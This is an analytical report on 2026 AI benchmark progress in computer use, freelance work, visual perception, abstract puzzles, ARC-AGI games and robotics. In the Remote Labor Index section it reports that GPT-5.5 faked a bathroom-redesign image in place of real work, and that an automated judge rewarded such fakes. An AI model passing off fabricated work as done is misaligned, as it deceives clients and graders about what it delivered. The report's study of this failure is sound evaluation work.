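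Agents have much more room to improve on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Steel.dev reports that partial scores, which give credit for each part of a task, exceed 75%, while no agent has fully completed more than 32.0% of the tasks. An agent that finished eight of the ten parts of every task would score 80% with partial credit and 0% on full completion. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of tasks that need no internet access, so it does not mean that Astra can finish nearly three quarters of them.

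### Testing the explanations

Models in early OSWorld runs often controlled the mouse poorly, which was the obvious explanation for the low scores of 2024. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this skill separately by asking a model to point to a particular button or menu in a screenshot of professional software. The best model scored 18.9% when the test appeared in January 2025. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7%.

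Between those two models, pointing errors fell by two thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%, but the credit they missed on OSWorld 2.0 fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. Pointing errors can explain much of the late start, but they were no longer the main obstacle in 2026. Qian likewise found that agents failed more often because they planned badly or did not check their results than because they carried out an action wrongly. But when *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where runs went wrong, click-based mistakes were still among the important causes.

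Better tools explain only part of the progress in web agents. Most BrowseComp questions required a browser, but a browser was of little use to a model that could not plan a search. At the benchmark's launch, browser access raised GPT-4o's score from 0.6% to 1.9%, while the reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without a browser. OpenAI's Deep Research, which combined reasoning with browsing, scored 51.5%.

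Deep Research had a third advantage because OpenAI had trained it on data meant to teach this kind of task. Such training helps address a shortage, since the web has plenty of text and code but few recordings of people's clicks matched with images of their screens. In a simulated office or website, a model can instead learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the script that checks the final state determines the reward.

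OpenAI attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's progress to "targeted training for professional environments". Fortune (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president of research, on how far the company had come since "aspirationally training for computer use". These remarks fit the timing of the rise in scores, but they don't separate the effect of the training from that of a better underlying model. Training in simulated environments is the most plausible cause of the rapid gains, though how much of them it explains is unknown.

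Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that the early benchmarks were too convenient. Most gave agents clean text versions of mostly static pages and a short list of permitted actions. It also argues that agents still avoid graphical interfaces where they can, which takes a great deal of computation, and that larger models and more tokens are a "dead end". The criticism of the early benchmarks is fair, and the low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 support it. The "dead end" claim looks premature. The record on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6% when the article appeared in July 2026, and Muse Spark 1.3, which was available by early September, raised it by more than half. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for Sol.

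### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do work that a client would pay for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, for which professionals earned more than $140,000 in total. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human graders compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

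At the benchmark's launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent's odds of success rose about sevenfold in those nine months, faster than on OSWorld, though from a much lower level.

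Some of that rise came from the test conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two, because it costs more to run. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same harness, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing either with the 2025 results, and the automation rate still nearly doubled between them.

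Unlike OSWorld, the index has no script that can grade the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% where human graders gave 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, the kind of skill that agents themselves lack. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can help to track progress, but using its scores as a training reward would encourage convincing fakes.

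Agents succeeded about as often on the index's long projects as on its short ones, so length doesn't explain the low scores in any simple way, and a time horizon would be meaningless here. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The variety of skills and the client's standard of quality seem to matter more than length. But almost all of these projects are long by OSWorld's standards, so the index doesn't measure how agents would do on five-minute jobs of the same kinds.

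Even a high automation rate would not show whether agents could automate whole occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the assignment is and get better at it over months.

### Learning from practice

EBR-bench tests that kind of improvement with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. A model plays the opening part of the game repeatedly, takes notes, and tries to achieve as many of 21 objectives as possible in its last few playthroughs. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The game requires little spatial reasoning, so weak vision should not hold models back.

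In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three scored far below an expert's 20 objectives. The game's main danger is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, not many more than the five a player gets by moving at random. The models also tried few different decks. A written strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes alone do not explain the low scores.

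The result lasted only until September, when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned the card because it let players bypass much of the game.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. The human scores come from 13 paid players who had up to 60 hours each. A high score could reflect a strong first attempt rather than learning, so Epoch also compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. In July, the extra playthroughs brought no measurable benefit. By October, they added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting and two to three to other leading models' scores. This is the first clear evidence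 on the benchmark that models learn from practice, but it concerns one game, and an outside audit found that models' notes often fill with irrelevant detail.

### How far behind computer use remains

OSWorld 2.0 reports both human times and completion rates, so it can be used to roughly update METR's 2025 estimate of the time horizon for computer use. A 32% success rate on tasks that take humans about 1.6 hours implies a horizon of about 40 minutes, if the odds of failure grow with task length as they do in METR's software suite. The 2025 estimate was about two minutes, so the horizon has grown about twentyfold in little more than a year, doubling every three to four months.

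METR measured a time horizon of about 40 minutes on software tasks for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Computer-use agents reached that level around September 2026, 21 months later. This estimate relies on a borrowed slope and treats every task as having the median length, so the true lag could easily be as short as one year or as long as two and a half. Still, it provides no evidence that the two-year gap has closed. Agents have caught up with people on short tasks checked by a script, but on longer tasks they have improved only about as fast as coding agents and so haven't narrowed the gap.

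## Visual perception

The best models answer college-level questions about images as well as human experts do, but still miscount objects and misread clock faces. The MMMU benchmark has 11,500 such questions in 30 subjects, combining text with charts, diagrams, maps and photographs. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on it. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 90.6% on a harder version and Vals AI had retired the test as saturated.

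Models scored far lower on simpler pictures. In a table from Alibaba Cloud, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 80.7% on MMMU but only 14.2% on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles on which adults average 94.1%.

### Answering without looking closely

The words of a question can reveal much of the answer. One sample question in the MMMU format asks what explains the trend in an image, with the options of migration to Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions and famine. A model that has learned how often history courses cover the Black Death can make a good guess before it processes the image. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without images, while guessing among four options yields 25%.

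*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati et al., 2026) measured how much images help by giving five models the same problems in several forms. The table shows the models' average accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Text only | Text and image | Text and a person's description of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason (physics) | 28.6% | 28.7% | 39.0% |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | 13.1% | 46.9% | 73.2% |

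The physics diagrams made almost no difference to the average score. The geometry diagrams helped a great deal, but models still missed much of what a person could describe. Given a written description, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had got wrong from the image. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of its own, so its main weakness was probably physics. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would score higher.

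When a task requires reading an image exactly, models can rely less on clues in the text. Chartography tests the reading of specialist charts such as survival curves and contour maps, and the best score listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page is 71.6%, by Gemini 4 Argon. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* suggests that poor perception also explains most failures on the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

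### Tests of simple seeing

BabyVision, released in January 2026, has 388 questions that Chen and colleagues based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The tasks include following one line through a tangle, matching a figure to its shadow and counting stacked blocks. The researchers discarded images that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts had to agree on every answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models, at 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. No model scored above 20.5% on counting blocks, some of which are hidden behind others, while the adults tested scored 100%.

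Eighty children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also answered 20 of the questions. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports average scores of about 40% for three-year-olds and 65% for six-year-olds, compared with 45% for Gemini 3 Pro. Chen and colleagues exaggerate when they write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", since that group missed more than half the questions. The children all came from one school population, so the ages are only a rough guide to the models' level.

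To build PerceptionBench, released in July 2026, Lin and colleagues traced models' failures on broader benchmarks to particular visual skills, then wrote questions that test each skill separately. The benchmark has 3,000 questions on ten skills, and the best of the 16 models tested scored 59.7%.

In November 2026, Su, Lin and colleagues released *HumanSightBench*, a benchmark of 2,876 questions with stricter checks that people find them easy. Each question had to be clear, have a single answer visible in the image, and be impossible to answer from the text alone. Three adults also had to answer it correctly within 60 seconds. They could zoom in but not edit the image.

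Models had three attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. Even so, GPT-6 Astra had the best score at 65.6%. Its results across the 21 skills tested ranged from 92.6% on recognising grids to 27.5% on counting, and no other model did better at counting.

Some errors show how expectations can override what is in the picture. When a speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. Another question is how many rings have the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. However, a person would have to count almost two matching rings a second to finish within the time limit, so at least one of these "easy" questions seems quite hard for people.

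As in Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers removed questions that models had already mastered. They did not report which models they used or how many questions they removed. The scores therefore show which gaps remain, but they don't measure how often GPT-6 Astra fails at everyday visual tasks or how fast models had been improving.

ClockBench uses a narrower task, reading 180 analogue clock faces, 37 of which show impossible times. Models must also work out the time after a given interval or after one hand moves. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the best model in the 2026 AI Index as GPT-5.4 High, which scored 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people.

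### How a language model receives an image

A language model represents each word or word fragment, called a token, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To process an image, software first cuts it into small squares called patches. A network called the vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, taking each patch's surroundings into account. A smaller network, the projector, then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for text.

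The model can then process words and images in one sequence. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts up to 256,000 tokens of mixed text, images and video.

Suppose each patch is 16 pixels wide and the model merges every four neighbouring patches into one vector. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches, which become 1,024 vectors. Each vector represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers across three colour channels.

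The language model in Alibaba's later Qwen3.8-27B uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, each of which could in principle hold everything in the square. Its actual contents depend on what the encoder learned to preserve in training and on whether software shrank the image beforehand.

### Lost detail

Models may perceive images poorly because fine details, such as the exact curve of an edge, are lost before the language model can use them. Consistent with this explanation, *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) found that every model tested became less accurate as images of simple shapes contained more elements. But accuracy could also fall if a model saw every shape and lost track while counting them.

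Results with tools are more informative. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision unaided and 85.6% when it could run code. Running code cut errors by 58%, so much of the information the model had missed was available in the original image. Code can enlarge part of an image, but it can also compare pixels directly, which bypasses the model's own vision, so the gain doesn't show that a closer look was enough.

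In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a closer look helps. They trained two models to find items in screenshots by cropping and enlarging parts of the image. The models first imitated successful examples, then trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised one model's PerceptionBench score by about 3 points and the other's by about 7, although that benchmark does not use screenshots.

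The researchers left the vision encoder unchanged, so the improvement came from choosing better where to look and using the encoder's output better. This suggests current encoders can capture more detail than models normally use. However, the gains were modest and leave most of the errors on PerceptionBench unexplained.

### Reasoning in words

Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". The model receives the image as vectors but reasons about it in words, and words describe some shapes poorly. For example, "the line curves left and then crosses another" could describe several lines in the same tangle.

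In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on 1,400 puzzles similar to BabyVision's, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its overall BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on mazes and other tracking tasks fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. These results are consistent with training mainly improving reasoning in words, although a drop of about one point is too small to show that tracking got worse.

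Long reasoning seems to have made Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 worse at telling the time. On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, the version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly scores 39.4%, while the version trained for long reasoning scores 14.4%. GPT-5 scores 32.8% in its chat version and 11.1% at its high-reasoning setting.

The pattern doesn't extend to other visual tasks. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of the same Qwen model scored slightly higher than the direct one (22.2% versus 19.5%). In the physics experiments by Jaiswal and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.0% with the original images and 55.9% when it first described each image and then worked only from its own description. Describing the images helped, probably because a physics diagram is easier to describe than a tangle of lines.

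Chen and colleagues also tried image generators, which can draw a route instead of describing it. None solved a single maze, so drawing alone does not remove the difficulty.

Recent progress in line tracing is the biggest problem for this explanation. On HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 7 of 25 line-tracing questions correctly (28%) and GPT-6 Astra answered 21 (84%). Even with so few questions, the increase is too large to dismiss as chance. Reasoning in words may make such tasks harder, but it evidently does not set a fixed limit on performance.

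### Scarce training data

The third explanation is that models have had too little relevant training. Web captions usually describe what is interesting about a picture and rarely state how many tiles are on a roof or which of several crossing lines leads to a door. If this is the main problem, suitable training should bring large gains without a new kind of model.

Qwen's results fit that prediction. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% on BabyVision, and Qwen3.8-27B, with the same number of parameters, scored 65.7% without tools. Qwen says it built the newer model on its earlier Qwen3.5 architecture, so training probably accounts for most of the gain.

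The improvement was also narrow. On RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, the score rose only from 84.1% to 85.9%. Qwen may therefore have trained the newer model on puzzles like those in BabyVision, which would improve particular skills more than vision in general. Memorised questions could also explain the improvement, since BabyVision is public and one of its authors works at Alibaba. But memorised BabyVision answers could not have helped the larger Qwen-3.8-Max on HumanSightBench, where it came second with 63.9% three months after Qwen released the Qwen3.8 series, on questions published after that release.

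A shortage of examples is easier to fix than a flaw in the architecture, because programs can generate images whose correct answers are already known. Yao and colleagues generated their training screenshots this way. When they rewarded the model only for a correct final answer, it got better at finding items on screens but worse on PerceptionBench. When they also rewarded it for enlarging the relevant area, both scores improved.

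Training is the best supported of the three explanations, because a large gain occurred without a larger model. The other two describe real difficulties, but better training appears able to reduce both.

### How fast models are improving

The table compares earlier and later scores on the same benchmarks. Its last column shows how long it took for the odds of a correct answer to double.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Doubling time |
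|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro | 64.0% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 90.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | About 9 months |
| PerceptionRubrics | 12.6% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 70.1% (Seed-2.0-Lite, 2026) | 5 to 6 months |
| ClockBench | 32.8% (GPT-5 Chat, August 2025) | 66.7% (best model, September 2026) | About 6 months |
| BabyVision, without tools | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 65.7% (Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026) | About 9 months |

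The MMMU Pro figure is adjusted for the 25% that guessing would yield. The BabyVision figure probably understates the speed of progress because Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model, and a leading one might score higher. Progress also varied among developers. In Qwen's table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores only 12.6% on BabyVision, no better than the 14.2% that Chen and colleagues found for Opus 4.5.

The estimated speed of progress on ClockBench depends more on the starting score than on anything else. Measured from the launch record of 13.3%, the odds doubled about every three months, but a doubling time of six months is a safer estimate. The launch record understated what existing models could do, since GPT-5 Chat was already available when the benchmark appeared and later scored 32.8%. ClockBench may also have changed its questions or scoring, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set the launch record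 according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, has a score of 18.9% on the later leaderboard.

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores models' descriptions of 1,038 crowded images against more than 10,000 criteria. A description scores zero if it gets any essential fact wrong, and each image has about four such facts. If errors are independent, a model that gets 60% of these facts right would get all four right for 13% of images, and a model that gets 90% right would do so for 66%. The sharp rise in scores may therefore reflect a smaller improvement in recognizing individual details.

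On HumanSightBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2% and its successor GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, scored 65.6%. On counting, the score rose from 10.7% to 27.5%. The odds of a correct answer increased 3.2-fold in both cases, so counting improved at the same relative rate as the overall score, although it is still much weaker than the other skills.

That gain may be inflated. If Su and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to remove easy questions, that would have lowered its score more than Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HumanSightBench is suspiciously low, below those of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash, even though it beat both on MMMU Pro. The line-tracing gain may be inflated for the same reason, although selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump.

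Visual perception has improved quickly from a low starting point. The odds of a correct answer have doubled roughly every five to nine months, a pace similar to that for science questions and factual recall. The odds on FrontierMath doubled every three months in 2026, so perception has fallen further behind mathematics. If the odds on ClockBench keep doubling about every six months, the best model will match the human score of 90.7% around the end of 2027.

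## Commonsense puzzles, physical reasoning and robots

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was much easier to make a computer match adults at checkers or intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Researchers now use the name Moravec's paradox for the idea that what is easy for people can be hard for machines. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes effort.

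Models' trouble with counting objects and tracing lines fits the paradox. The broad form of the paradox also predicts that AI will lag on commonsense puzzles, on questions about space and physics, and most of all in controlling robots.

### Trick questions and coloured grids

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and social behaviour, often with misleading wording. A question in this style gives the number of ice cubes someone drops into a hot frying pan each minute and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. Adding up the numbers gives the wrong answer because the ice has melted.

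SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7%, from nine people without specialist knowledge. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4% in November 2025, according to SimpleBench. Claude Fable scored 81.9% in June 2026, according to Doroshenko. By 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench*. Adjusted for guessing among six options, the odds of a correct answer doubled about every seven months over those two years.

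The best models have roughly caught up with ordinary people on this test. Fable 5.1's three-point lead is too small to mean much. Epoch AI notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions, and a different nine could easily have scored a few points higher or lower.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use no language. In the original version, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can learn the answers in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles.

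ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires more reasoning steps. A typical puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds on the original. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in April 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% later that year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026. On the original benchmark, several models share a top score of 98.5%.

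The official human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two testers solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that a typical tester would score about 53%, and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, has given an average of 60%. By either figure, models passed the average person well before they approached 100%.

Training on similar puzzles may have helped. In tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still used "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data included a lot of ARC material, by accident or on purpose, but they can't say how much it raised the scores.

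### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make such preparation harder. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover, for example, that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and then work out what the finished picture should look like.

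Games have several levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 5. A model that finished only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions, would score 6/15 × 25%, or 10%.

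Squaring the efficiency ratio gives inefficient players very low scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just before that limit would complete the whole benchmark but score only about 4%. A score near zero may therefore hide some progress, and a modest improvement in efficiency can raise the score sharply.

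ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, again because at least two testers finished each one. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so matching the baseline on every level is considerably better than an average tester's performance.

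### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When the benchmark appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% later that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games. The models usually noticed what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level depended on the real rule, and the model never recovered.

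Scores then rose extremely quickly. The table gives ARC Prize's results for several models on both newer benchmarks.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
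| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |

Part of the rise came from changes to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

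ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a harness that preserved the hidden reasoning and used compaction. Preserved reasoning may not be the main cause of the difference. At the lowest setting, with no extra reasoning, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness and 35.2% in the standard one, so a good record of earlier play probably helps a great deal by itself.

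The harness accounts for only part of the jump. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness added another 37 points. The split would be different if the harness were changed first, since the second harness would have raised GPT-5.6's score too, but the gain from the model would still be large. In the second harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

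Researchers disagree about what held earlier models back. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. It concludes that models could already perceive the games well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. The Duke result doesn't settle the question, because the harness let the model run code on the grids, which can help with both perception and planning.

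Targeted training is the hardest of the possible causes to assess. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions would help little, but a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same kind. ARC Prize's account of Astra's result mentions no sign of this. The scores of small models are weak evidence against it. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days after Sonnet 5.5, and a simple training method for such games should have helped both, unless Haiku was too small to benefit. Astra also mastered the board game Earthborne Rangers that September, which suggests a more general ability to learn unfamiliar games. Ability was probably the largest cause and the harness the next largest, but how much targeted training contributed is unknown.

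The gap between large and small models is much wider on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. Inkling 2 Small was two points behind Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but 70 points behind on ARC-AGI-3's games. Differences in harness may account for some of this, and the squared score exaggerates it. ARC Prize also describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that falls just short of that understanding may score almost nothing.

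Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, costing about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The games are also much simpler than ordinary life, since their rules never change, chance plays no part, and each has a definite goal.

### Space and physics in pictures and video

In the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), a model sees 100 drawings of a ball above a set of ramps and three buckets, and must predict which bucket the ball will land in each time. Epoch AI's *VPCT* reports that three volunteers answered every question correctly, while guessing would yield 33%. The physics is easy, but a small gap between two ramps can change the answer, so a model may fail because it misread the drawing rather than because it mispredicted the ball's path. Small differences between models also mean little, because some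 scores come from a single run and a score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

VSI-Bench tests a broader understanding of space, with more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes. When the benchmark appeared in December 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.4%. The best average listed in Wizwand's *Human Level* as of March 2026 was 65.1%, compared with 79.2% for people.

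| Question type | People | Model with the best average |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a room | 45.9% | 67.1% |
| Size of an object | 60.4% | 67.8% |
| Distance in metres | 47.0% | 54.8% |
| Direction of one object from another | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Number of objects | 94.3% | 69.6% |
| Order in which objects appeared | 100% | 67.9% |
| Which object is closer | 94.7% | 64.8% |
| Planning a route | 95.8% | 43.0% |

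The model was better than people at estimating measurements, which most people rarely practise, but far worse at judging which of several objects is closest or how to walk across a room, which people do all day. This contrast is an example of Moravec's paradox within a single benchmark. Familiar object sizes may help the model with the measurements, since someone who knows how large a typical bed is can estimate the size of a bedroom without much sense of its layout.

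The odds of a correct answer doubled in about 13 months from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the best listed model, slower than the five to nine months typical of other vision tests. The comparison is rough because numerical answers earn partial credit and the list may omit stronger commercial models. Wizwand's *Human Estimate* shows a similarly slow rise on a test of three-dimensional relations in images. The best model score rose from 57.5% in April 2025 to 67% in January 2026 and had not improved by May, compared with 95.7% for people.

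Newer tests are designed to prevent models from answering by association. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on numerical questions about videos, such as how fast an object is moving, given its size. Across more than 3,300 examples, models relied more on remembered facts than on the video. A model might give a typical speed for a car without measuring how far this one moved. MVPBench, a benchmark included in Facebook's *Leaderboard*, uses pairs of videos that look almost the same but have opposite correct answers. A model that goes by the general appearance of the scene will answer both the same way and get one wrong.

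All the VSI-Bench and three-dimensional scores above predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra made large gains on simple visual tasks, so the gap in spatial reasoning has probably narrowed since then, but by how much is uncertain.

### Robots in simulated kitchens

Robotics scores depend heavily on how long and varied the tasks are. RLBench tests short actions, such as stacking objects, with a simulated robot arm. Robots learn each of its 18 standard tasks from 100 demonstrations. Stanford HAI reports that the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026.

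The tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K are much longer. Its 1,000 activities come from surveys of what people would like robots to do at home, and a robot may have to search several rooms, open cupboards and cook. The best team in the benchmark's 2025 contest fully completed the task in 12.4% of its attempts. Stanford HAI writes that robots succeed in 12% of "real household tasks", but that figure appears to be the BEHAVIOR result, which comes from a simulator. Success rates for physical robots in people's homes could well be lower.

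The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, including the 50 from the year before. The robot has wheels, a movable torso and two arms. An attempt succeeds only if the robot meets every condition of the task. A Q-score also gives partial credit, so a robot that meets three of four conditions gets 0.75. The time limit was 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration, down from twice the average in 2025.

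| System | Tasks | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, hidden tests | 50 | 0.26 | 12.4% |
| 2026 ninth place, public tests | 100 | 0.446 | 27.3% |
| A²-MEAS, 2026, public tests | 100 | 0.641 | 45.4% |

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-place system. The A²-MEAS figures come from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics. Comparing 12.4% with 45.4% would suggest that the odds of success rose almost sixfold in a year. Some of that gain may come from choosing models that did well on the public tests. Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge rules, hidden tests decide the official ranking. The selection bias was small in 2025, when the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, scored about the same on the public and hidden tests.

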